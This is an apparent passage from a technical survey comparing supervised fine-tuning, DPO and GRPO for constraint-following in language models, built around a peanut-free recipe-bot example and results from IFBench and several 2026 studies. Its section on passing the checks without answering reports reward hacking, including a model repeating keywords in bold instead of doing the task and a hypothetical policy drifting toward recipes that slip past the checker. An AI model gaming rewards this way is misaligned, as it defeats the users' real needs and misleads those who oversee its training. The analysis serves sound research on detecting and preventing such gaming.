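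The model didn't write a relabelled answer for the new request, so GRPO has no group to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues therefore adapted Reinforce++, a related algorithm that compares rewards across a larger batch.

For each request, the model writes six answers, and the program relabels two that failed, giving priority to answers that the model was uncertain about while writing and answers that meet more of the constraints. The number of constraints met counts for more as training goes on. The table shows the share of requests for which each version of two models met every constraint. IFBench is harder than IFEval and uses unfamiliar constraints.

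| Training | Llama-3.2-3B, IFEval | Llama-3.2-3B, IFBench | Qwen2.5-7B, IFEval | Qwen2.5-7B, IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 23.8 | 72.6 | 26.2 |
| SFT on GPT-5's answers | 73.0 | 24.8 | 75.6 | 27.9 |
| DPO | 74.3 | 22.1 | 66.9 | 25.9 |
| RL, all-or-nothing reward | 77.6 | 25.3 | 76.2 | 31.1 |
| RL, share of constraints met | 79.1 | 26.6 | 77.3 | 31.6 |
| RL with relabelling | 83.6 | 30.4 | 81.0 | 35.8 |

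Partial credit helped only slightly, and relabelling raised every score by about another four points. Some of that gain came from choosing the failures well. With failures picked at random, Qwen scored 79.5 on IFEval and 33.7 on IFBench.

SFT did much worse than RL on the same requests. But this wasn't the strongest version of SFT, because its demonstrations came from GPT-5, a very different model, rather than from the trained model's own passing answers. In the maths experiments by Hou and colleagues, the source and number of demonstrations accounted for most of the gap between SFT and RL. The DPO pairs had a similar weakness. GPT-5 wrote every preferred answer and Qwen2.5-7B wrote every rejected one, so a model could lower the DPO loss by learning to sound like GPT-5.

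Relabelling is easy in this study because each request is a task followed by a list of constraints. A parent's message is harder to edit. If the program deletes "no peanuts" but leaves "my son is allergic", the model learns that a peanut satay suits an allergic child. Similarly, if the checker misses groundnut oil in a satay recipe, the program labels that recipe a perfect answer to a peanut-free request.

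### Do the skills carry over to new constraints?

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, asked whether models learn to follow constraints in general or just the ones that developers train them on. IFEval, the usual test, has only 25 kinds of constraint, and some models as small as two billion parameters score above 80%. The researchers suspected that developers had trained their models on the same kinds.

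They therefore built IFBench, which has 58 new kinds of constraint. One requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. The 300 test prompts combine these constraints with requests that real users had sent to a chatbot, and people checked that each constraint suited its request. At the time, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

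For training, the researchers wrote another 29 kinds of constraint, none of which appear in IFBench, and added those from IFEval. They attached up to six constraints to each of tens of thousands of ordinary requests, avoiding constraints that contradict each other. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the reward for each answer was a weighted sum of its results on the checks.

Tülu-3-8B-DPO had already gone through SFT and DPO when GRPO raised its scores from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench. Some of what the model learned carried over to the new constraints in IFBench, though it still failed more than half the time on them.

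Variety in the training data helped here, as it did for demonstrations. Training on up to five or six constraints per request gave the best results, even though no IFBench prompt has more than two. The range of numbers in the constraints also mattered. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than one trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did at least as well as the one trained only on the test range. A developer training a recipe model should probably include time limits from 10 minutes to several hours, even if most users ask for 20 or 30 minutes.

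The researchers also compared GRPO with DPO on the same prompts and checks. For DPO, they collected answers from five other models and paired answers that met every constraint with answers that broke at least one.

| Starting model and further training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu after SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| The same, then DPO | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| The same, then GRPO | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| Tülu after SFT and DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 |
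| The same, then more DPO | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| The same, then GRPO | 89.7 | 30.6 |

GRPO beat DPO in every comparison, but its lead was larger on familiar constraints. Starting from the SFT model, GRPO led by 8.9 points on IFEval, which tests familiar constraints, and by 3.4 on IFBench, which tests new ones. The IFBench lead is about ten of the 300 prompts and could be chance. Both GRPO models also scored far below the 44.6 that GRPO reached on IFBench in another run from the second model's starting point, so details of the data or settings mattered more for new constraints than the choice between GRPO and DPO.

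The comparison also changed the source of the training answers along with the algorithm. The GRPO models learned from their own answers, while the DPO models learned from other models' answers. Swamy and colleagues found that DPO itself improves when the model being trained writes the answers in its preference pairs.

Pyatkin and colleagues note that their checking programs could select demonstrations as well as preference pairs, but they tested only the pairs. Because they didn't train a model by SFT on the answers that passed, their results don't show whether imitating those answers would have worked as well as GRPO.

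They also tried leaving out imitation by applying GRPO to base models, which had learned only to continue text, and prompting them to reason before answering. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B reached 53.7 on IFBench, while the version that had already learned to follow instructions reached 45.9. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 also scored higher when they started from the base model. The reasoning prompt and a higher limit on answer length may explain much of the difference.

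RL on constraints taught the base Qwen model to meet them, but the model still lacked the general skills that SFT usually provides. It solved 15.3% of the school maths problems in one benchmark, compared with 83.2% for the Tülu model after the same kind of training. It scored 1.1 on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model.

Users often add a constraint after reading a first answer, as when a parent replies to the satay recipe, "Sorry, no peanuts." When trained on both single requests and such follow-ups, the instruction-following Qwen model scored 72.9 on the follow-up version of IFBench and 54.8 on the ordinary version, compared with 71.7 and 45.9 when trained only on single requests.

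Newer models do much better on IFBench. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a public leaderboard, ranks Grok 4.3 first at 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each. IFEval no longer separates the best models. LLM Stats, a site that compiles scores, lists Qwen3.5-27B at 95%.

A model that is strong in other respects isn't always good at following instructions. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute that created IFBench, published scores of 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 4.7, which tied with that Gemini model on a broad index of ability, scored between 54% and 59%. A researcher at Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that developers invest heavily in training models for coding and tool use, and that progress there rarely improves instruction following.

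The constraints in IFBench have been public since 2025, so some developers may now train on them, and a high score is weaker evidence of generalization than it was. A high score on either IFBench or IFEval is also little evidence that a model will account for a user's allergies.

### Passing the checks without answering

The recipe "Boil noodles for nine minutes. Eat." contains no peanuts and meets the time limit. A model that learns to write recipes like this can earn a full reward from the two checks without being useful to the family. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose.

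One of Pyatkin and colleagues' models did something similar when prompted to work out how much a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit. The answer had to be at least 972 words long and include several highlighted passages and certain keywords, including "interview" at least five times. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold type and never worked out the price.

Training also worsened the model's answers to ordinary requests. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its results on maths and general knowledge fell by only one or two points. When GPT-4.1 compared the model's answers to the test prompts without seeing the constraints, it preferred the ones from before training.

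Some of this may be a reasonable choice between conflicting demands. The researchers give the example of a tiramisu recipe that uses no word twice, which can hardly be good. Their trained models tend to put the constraint first. The parent wants that when the constraint is an allergy, but a user who asks for a short recipe still needs the cooking times.

To repair the damage, the researchers added a general reward model, which scores how well an answer responds to the prompt. If V is the reward from the checks and S is the reward model's score, the final reward is

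- V + 1 if V is above 0 and S is above 7;
- V − 0.5 if V is above 0 and S is 7 or less;
- V if V is 0 or less.

The threshold of 7 is about the average score. A string of keywords would presumably score well below 7 and so earn 1.5 less than a proper answer that met the same constraints.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| RL on the checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
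| RL on the checks and the reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The repair restored most of the AlpacaEval score but lost about three quarters of the gain on IFBench. This result may overstate the conflict between the two goals, because the repaired model was trained for only 1,100 steps and wrote eight answers per prompt instead of 16.

In the noodle example, the formula can score an unsafe recipe above a safe one, because V is above zero as soon as a recipe meets one constraint. Suppose each constraint is worth 1. A peanut satay that is on time and reads well earns 1 + 1 = 2, while a recipe that is safe and on time but bland earns 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. The reward model's bonus makes up for the point the satay loses by containing peanuts. The developer can fix this by awarding the bonus only to recipes that pass the peanut check, as in the gated reward.

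### When a model does the checking

Code can count words, but it can't tell whether a recipe is clear, or whether "a good spoonful of the usual sauce" contains peanut. Researchers often have a language model judge such things during training. They commonly call a constraint "hard" if code can check it and "soft" if checking it takes judgment. A ban on peanuts can be soft in this sense even though the parent needs it to be followed without exception.

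Peng and colleagues tested code and model judges on pairs of answers where one followed the instructions better. (Their test set is also called IFBench but is unrelated to the one above.) The table shows how often each method picked the better answer, depending on what the worse answer got wrong. QwQ-32B is a model trained to reason at length before it answers.

| Method | Broke a constraint that code can check | Broke one that needs judgment |
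|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 60.6% | 13.2% |
| QwQ-32B alone | 31.5% | 48.1% |
| Code and QwQ-32B | 61.3% | 48.1% |

These figures can fall below 50%, presumably because a method that gives both answers the same verdict is counted as not picking the right one. QwQ was especially poor at checking lengths and keywords, so the developer should check those with code.

Despite these errors, the combination worked well as a reward. Peng and colleagues collected 22,000 requests with an average of 6.2 constraints each and used them to train the SFT version of Tülu 3 with GRPO. The model's IFEval score rose from 68.4 to 84.5, and its AlpacaEval score rose from 7.9 to 22.0, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' training had lowered the AlpacaEval score. Judging style and content as well as length may have prevented the worst reward hacking. The SFT model also had more room to improve than one that had already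 gone through DPO.

Their reward is the average of two verdicts, one on all the constraints that code can check and one on all the others. A recipe of the right length could therefore get half the reward even if it contains peanuts. They also mention multiplying the verdicts, which would give that recipe no reward. QwQ judges all the remaining constraints together, so it might miss the peanuts in a satay sauce while checking tone and difficulty. Asking about each hard constraint separately seems safer.

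Judging is slow, however. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) asked people to rank 50 groups of five answers by how many constraints they met, then compared several judges with the human rankings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect agreement, QwQ-32B scored 73.2 and took 35.7 seconds per group. A small reward model the researchers trained to judge one constraint at a time scored 61.2 and took 0.3 seconds. Scoring 16 recipes for each of 10,000 requests, one after another, would take QwQ about 13 days and the small model less than three hours.

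They trained the small model without any human labels. For each constraint, they had a language model answer the request once with the constraint and once without it, then labelled the first answer as complying and the second as not complying. If the constraint is "no peanuts", these labels make sense for satay, which usually contains peanuts unless someone asks for it without them. But a tomato pasta contains no peanuts either way, so the second label would be wrong. A recipe developer could use the method only for dishes that the constraint would change.

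The small model wasn't good enough to replace code. When it alone provided the reward, the policy scored 67.5 on IFEval, compared with 71.7 when code checked what it could.

A judge's mistakes do more harm in RL than in a filter, because RL trains the model toward whatever scores highest. Suppose that 80% of the bot's satay recipes contain peanut butter, which the judge always catches, 1% contain groundnut paste, which it always misses, and 19% are safe. Filtering removes the peanut butter recipes, leaving groundnut paste in 5% of the accepted ones.

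Suppose the developer trains with the gated reward, and the groundnut satays earn 1.0 because they taste better, while the safe ones earn 0.75. RL can make the groundnut satays far more common, even with a penalty for drifting from the starting policy. Their share of all satays rises from 1% to 89% by the formula for the best policy under such a penalty, with β = 0.05, and the checker would still report no violations.

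The developer therefore needs to test the model with a checker that played no part in its training. Zhang and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3.1 as the judge in both training and testing, so their results on benchmarks that need a judge may partly reflect what it tends to miss. The two benchmarks in the table above use code instead of a judge. During training, people who know about allergies should regularly read the satay recipes with the highest rewards. If the reward keeps rising while they find more groundnut paste, the developer should stop training, correct the checker and go back to a version of the model from before the paste started appearing more often.

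## Imitation and reward tried on the same task

Most comparisons so far used word counts, card games or maths problems. Three experiments from 2026 applied both SFT and GRPO to tasks that are in some way closer to the noodle example: recipes without certain ingredients, power grids whose numbers have to balance, and delivery routes with a length limit.

### A ban on five ingredients

In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct never to use garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. For SFT, the original model wrote a recipe for each of 900 dishes, and a program replaced the banned ingredients with fixed substitutes, such as olive oil for butter. For GRPO, the model wrote eight recipes for each of 300 dishes, and the reward was the share of the five ingredients that a recipe left out. Empty or very short answers received no reward, so the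 model couldn't score well by refusing to write a recipe.

The test used 100 other dishes and asked four questions about each. The results for SFT and GRPO are averages over three training runs.

| Question | What the score counts | Untrained | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you use? | Answers with none of the five | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
| What would a professional chef use? | Answers with at least one of the five | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% |
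| What would a chef use that you would avoid? | Average number of the five named | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| You have been trained to avoid some ingredients. Which? | Answers naming at least one of the five | 65% | 19.0% | 18.7% |

Imitation taught the model to avoid the banned words about as well as the reward did, and the two-point gap could easily be chance. The demonstrations suited the task well because they contained no banned words, which was also the test's criterion, and were otherwise in the model's own style, which helped in the maths experiments by Hou and colleagues.

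But the ban was the same for every dish, and the training prompts never mentioned it. The experiment therefore tests whether a model learns a standing rule, like the school kitchen's ban on peanuts, not whether it follows a new request. A model can pass by making the five banned names unlikely in every answer, and the second row of the table suggests that this is roughly what happened.

Agarwal describes the fall in that row as a loss of knowledge. But the test only measures what the model writes, so the model may still have the knowledge and have learned not to write the words. Either way, a bot trained like this might leave peanuts off the list when a parent asks what a restaurant's satay usually contains. GRPO may have done more damage because its reward depended only on the five names, while SFT also trained the model to reproduce the rest of each recipe.

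Neither trained model could list its bans. The third question slightly exaggerates this failure, because few dishes normally contain all five ingredients and a perfect answer would often name only two or three. But even the untrained model named more. Adding 20 examples that listed all five ingredients to the SFT data didn't raise the score, and compliance fell to 78%. In contrast, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuned models can describe behaviour they have learned, even when training changed very few parameters. Still, a developer who wants to know what a bot avoids would do better to test its recipes than to ask it.

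### A reward that depends on the question

Agarwal tried to repair the damage with a reward that depended on whether the question was about the model's own choice of ingredients or a chef's. The model wrote eight answers about what it would use itself and was rewarded when an answer left out the banned ingredients. It also wrote eight about what a chef would use and was rewarded when an answer included them. The program compared each answer only with other answers to the same kind of question.

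This failed, leaving both results close to the untrained model's. After training, the model left out all five ingredients in only 3% of its own lists, and 91% of its lists for a chef included at least one. During training, one reward tended to fall as the other rose, with a correlation of about −0.85 after averaging out random variation.

A model that ignores the difference between the questions would produce this pattern. If it leaves out 70% of the banned ingredients whichever question it gets, its reward is 0.7 for its own recipes and 0.3 for the chef's, and any change that raises one reward lowers the other by the same amount. It can raise both only by using the words that identify who is cooking.

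A policy could do that, because the prompts are different. Agarwal trained a small set of added parameters on 300 dishes and limits the conclusion to training on that scale. Agarwal also didn't try SFT on demonstrations that include butter for the chef and leave it out for the model, so the failure doesn't show that imitation would have done better at a ban that depends on the request.

### A puzzle about the model's internal signals

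Agarwal also looked for signs of the ban inside a model, using small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's activations before it wrote a recipe which of the five ingredients it would leave out. The best probe was right 83.8% of the time, compared with 77.4% for a predictor that ignored the dish and always gave the more common outcome for each ingredient. The model's own answers about what it would use were more accurate, at 87.8%. Agarwal concludes that the trained model has access to its bans when it writes a recipe and fails only when it has to list them.

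However, the study doesn't identify the model it probed, and the figures don't fit either of the successful models. The probed model left out garlic in only 19% of dishes, so it can't have avoided all five ingredients in more than 19%. The reported accuracies imply that it left out each of the other four in 67% to 94% of dishes. If these omissions were independent, all five would be missing from about 6% of dishes.

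That is close to the 4% for the untrained model and the 3% for the model trained with the failed reward, and far from 90%. The probes were therefore probably run on one of those two models. If so, the results provide little evidence about how a model trained with SFT or GRPO stores a ban, and the 87.8% can't show that a model still had access to a ban it had learned.

### Power grids that don't balance

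In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Optimize Under Constraints?*, Bernier, Ghamizi and colleagues (2026) studied constraints that require calculation and are much harder than a ban on five words. They gave models a description of a power grid and asked for the output of each generator and the voltage at each junction. Outputs and voltages had to stay within limits, and the power entering each junction had to match the power leaving it. The best plan is the cheapest one that meets these conditions.

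The researchers used SFT to train three ordinary models on plans from a solver, a program built for such problems. They used GRPO to train two models that reason before answering. The reward was 0.5 for an answer in the right format plus the share of constraints the plan met.

SFT made more answers readable and brought their numbers closer to the solver's. But it barely changed the share of constraints met, which was about 55% to 60% for most models before and after training.

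This result mostly reflects how the score combines the checks, rather than partial success. Even before training, the models kept almost every output and voltage within its limits. The balance checks make up about 40% of the total, so a model that balances no junctions can still score about 60%. The table shows the balance checks separately, as the average share of junctions that balanced.

| Model and training | 14 junctions, before | 14 junctions, after | 30 junctions, before | 30 junctions, after |
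|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, SFT | 2.8% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, SFT | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 7.5% | 6.3% | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B, GRPO | 3.9% | 1.4% | 10.6% | 24.6% |

The best result came from GRPO, which more than doubled the share of junctions one model balanced on the larger grid. That model also balanced 17.8% of junctions when the researchers removed a power line, so it hadn't just memorized plans for the intact grid. But both methods helped every model on the larger grid and made most models worse on the smaller one. The reasoning models had started far ahead, and no model was trained both ways, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of GRPO's lead came from the reward.

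Even 24.6% is far from a usable plan, since one unbalanced junction breaks the constraint. The study doesn't report how many plans passed every check, which a grid operator would need to know.

### The objective or the model's ability?

These results could mean that imitation was the wrong objective, or that the models couldn't do the calculation under any objective. Most of the evidence supports the second explanation. A solver finds a plan by repeating a long calculation and correcting its errors each time, while the models had to do the arithmetic without tools. Replacing imitation with a reward for meeting the constraints often didn't help. Models with 32 billion parameters did no better than those with 8 billion, and a more detailed prompt barely changed the results.

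*MDP-GRPO* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary writing tasks. RL with automatic checks raised compliance with format, punctuation and length rules close to 100%, but helped much less with constraints that depended on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language. The paper suggests that such rewards correct failures to comply better than they add knowledge.

The objective may still have affected the results of the power-grid experiment. A readable plan that met every limit but balanced nothing earned about 1.1 of the possible 1.5 points. On the 30-junction grid, balancing one more junction added only about 0.013 points. If a group also contained an unreadable answer, which earned 0, most of the difference in reward would have come from the format.

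The main comparison may also understate what SFT can do, because its prompts included solved examples, although SFT had trained the models to answer without them. When the researchers left out the examples on the smallest grid, the fine-tuned Llama met 63.8% of the constraints and Qwen2.5-32B met 64.7%. Both are above the 60% that Bernier and colleagues say only GRPO clearly exceeded. However, they give no such score for the untrained models, so these results may not be due to SFT. The scores also exclude unreadable answers, which made up about a fifth of Qwen2.5-32B's.

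Timing the noodles takes only a few additions, so it is much easier than balancing a grid. But the developer should still check whether the bot can add up a schedule correctly before choosing a training method. If it can't, letting it call a small program that adds up the minutes may help more than a new loss or reward.

### Routes that slightly exceed the limit

The task in the third experiment is harder than the banned-word task but easier than the power-grid task. In *VLM Fine-Tuning for End-to-End Combinatorial Optimization*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve seven kinds of planning problem from text and pictures. In the orienteering problem, for example, each stop earns points, and the aim is to collect as many as possible without exceeding a maximum distance.

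The model was first trained with SFT on 500,000 examples of each problem, with very good solutions from specialized solvers, and then with GRPO on at most 3,200 further examples. The GRPO reward combined constraint satisfaction with solution quality, but quality counted only if the solution met every constraint, as in the gated reward for noodles. For each test problem, the model wrote eight answers, and a program kept the best valid one.

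The approach builds on a text-only version from *Large Language Models as End-to-end Combinatorial Optimization Solvers* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025). The table shows how often each version's answers broke at least one constraint.

| Problem | Text and pictures, after SFT | After SFT and RL | Best of eight | Text only, after SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit every city once and return | 22% | 2% | 0% | 11% | 9% |
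| Collect points within a distance limit | 37% | 3% | 0% | 46% | 8% |
| Deliver goods without overloading a vehicle | 52% | 23% | 2% | 41% | 20% |
| Choose points with no links between them | 14% | 5% | 3% | 20% | 17% |
| Choose points that touch every link | 6% | 5% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Put jobs in order, the same on every machine | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Schedule jobs with different machine orders | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

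Imitation alone taught the models to meet many of these constraints. After SFT, Qwen2.5-7B met every constraint in 98% of the problems about touching every link, while Qwen2.5-72B, ten times its size, did so in only 5% without special training. Because the prompts stated the limits, and these changed from problem to problem, this experiment is a better test than the ingredient ban of whether a model can obey a limit given in the request.

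RL helped most with distance and vehicle capacity. Jiang and colleagues found that most of the invalid answers after SFT exceeded a limit only slightly, which they call "over-greedy" behaviour. They attribute it to SFT not giving the model explicit information about the constraints, but the prompts included the limits, so the model did see them.

The demonstrations may be part of the cause. A route that collects as many points as possible will often use nearly all the distance allowed, so a small mistake in copying it can put the model's route over the limit. Suppose a recipe bot is asked for dishes that take at most 20 minutes, and its dishes take as long as the demonstrated ones, give or take a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one minute. If the demonstrated dishes take 19.5 minutes, 31% of the bot's will exceed the limit. If they take 17 minutes, which leaves more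 room for error, only about 0.1% will.

In the text-only experiment, RL made the model leave more room below the limits. A developer could try to get the same effect by choosing demonstrations with some time to spare. Neither study tested this, so we don't know how much of RL's advantage would remain.

The extra room came with worse scores. For the distance problem, the average shortfall from the best known score rose from 2.3% to 4.3% in the text-only model and from 1.7% to 2.1% in the other. These averages leave out invalid answers, so some of the rise may come from harder problems that the models could solve only after RL. Users would probably accept a slightly worse answer if it met their constraints.

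RL also seems to have made good answers more frequent without teaching the model an entirely new skill. Jiang and colleagues found that the SFT model could perform about as well as the RL model with more attempts at each problem. This requires an exact check to pick out valid answers. *Hard Constraints Meet Soft Generation* (2026) notes that neither reward shaping nor discarding bad answers guarantees a valid one, and adds a step that repairs solutions.

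### What the differences can explain

The type of constraint partly explains the contrast. Both methods worked for banned words because the model could obey without calculating anything. With routes, SFT often came close to a valid answer, and RL corrected many of the answers that slightly exceeded the limit. With power grids, the models' plans were usually so far from balanced that neither method produced a usable one.

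The quality of the demonstrations explains less. In all three experiments, the demonstrations met the constraints almost perfectly, as measured by the test, because a program had replaced the banned words or a solver had found the solution. The violations after SFT therefore came mostly from the model copying the demonstrations imperfectly. Imitation might do worse with recipes from human cooks, who make more mistakes than these programs. Training with a reward would probably do worse too, because a program can't check a recipe for peanuts as reliably as it can check distances.

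We can't tell from these studies how much the loss itself mattered. Agarwal started both methods from the same model but used 900 dishes for SFT and 300 for GRPO. Bernier and colleagues used different models for the two methods. Yan and colleagues applied RL only after SFT and didn't test whether more imitation, such as training on the model's own valid answers, would have helped as much as RL.

A more controlled experiment found almost no benefit from adding RL to SFT. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained a three-billion-parameter model to find faults in the settings and logs of computing jobs. A program scored each answer from 0 to 1, with partial credit. On the harder test set, SFT on 1,200 correct answers raised the average score from 0.309 to 0.828. Adding GRPO raised it only to 0.830, a difference that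 could be due to chance. GRPO alone, without demonstrations, reached 0.325.

Sagtani and Garg suggest that GRPO had little to learn from because the SFT model tended to repeat its mistakes. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks that it hadn't fully solved, three attempts all earned the same score. The planning models could often find a valid answer with a few more attempts, which may be why RL helped them more. But the fault-finding study used only 60 steps of RL, a low learning rate and one training run, and its demonstrations were perfect. RL could have helped more with longer training or worse demonstrations.

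In the noodle example, this suggests a quick test before any RL. After SFT, the developer can sample 16 recipes for each request that the bot fails and check whether any pass. If none do, the developer should add new demonstrations before starting RL.

The developer should also measure answer quality, not just compliance. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a company that tried SFT, DPO and GRPO on the same instruction-following data. DPO didn't improve compliance and made answers about 1.5 times as long. GRPO raised compliance quickly, but the answers became much shorter and less useful. Agarwal's four questions don't measure whether the recipes were still good to eat, so the ingredient experiment could have missed a similar decline.

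To find out whether the noodle bot needs a reward or just better demonstrations, the developer could start with two copies of the same SFT model. Each would write 16 recipes for the same requests, and the same checkers would test the recipes for peanuts and time. One copy would then train to imitate its own passing recipes, while the other would train with GRPO. Both would repeat this for the same number of rounds. The final test would again include a ban kept out of training, such as a ban on sesame.
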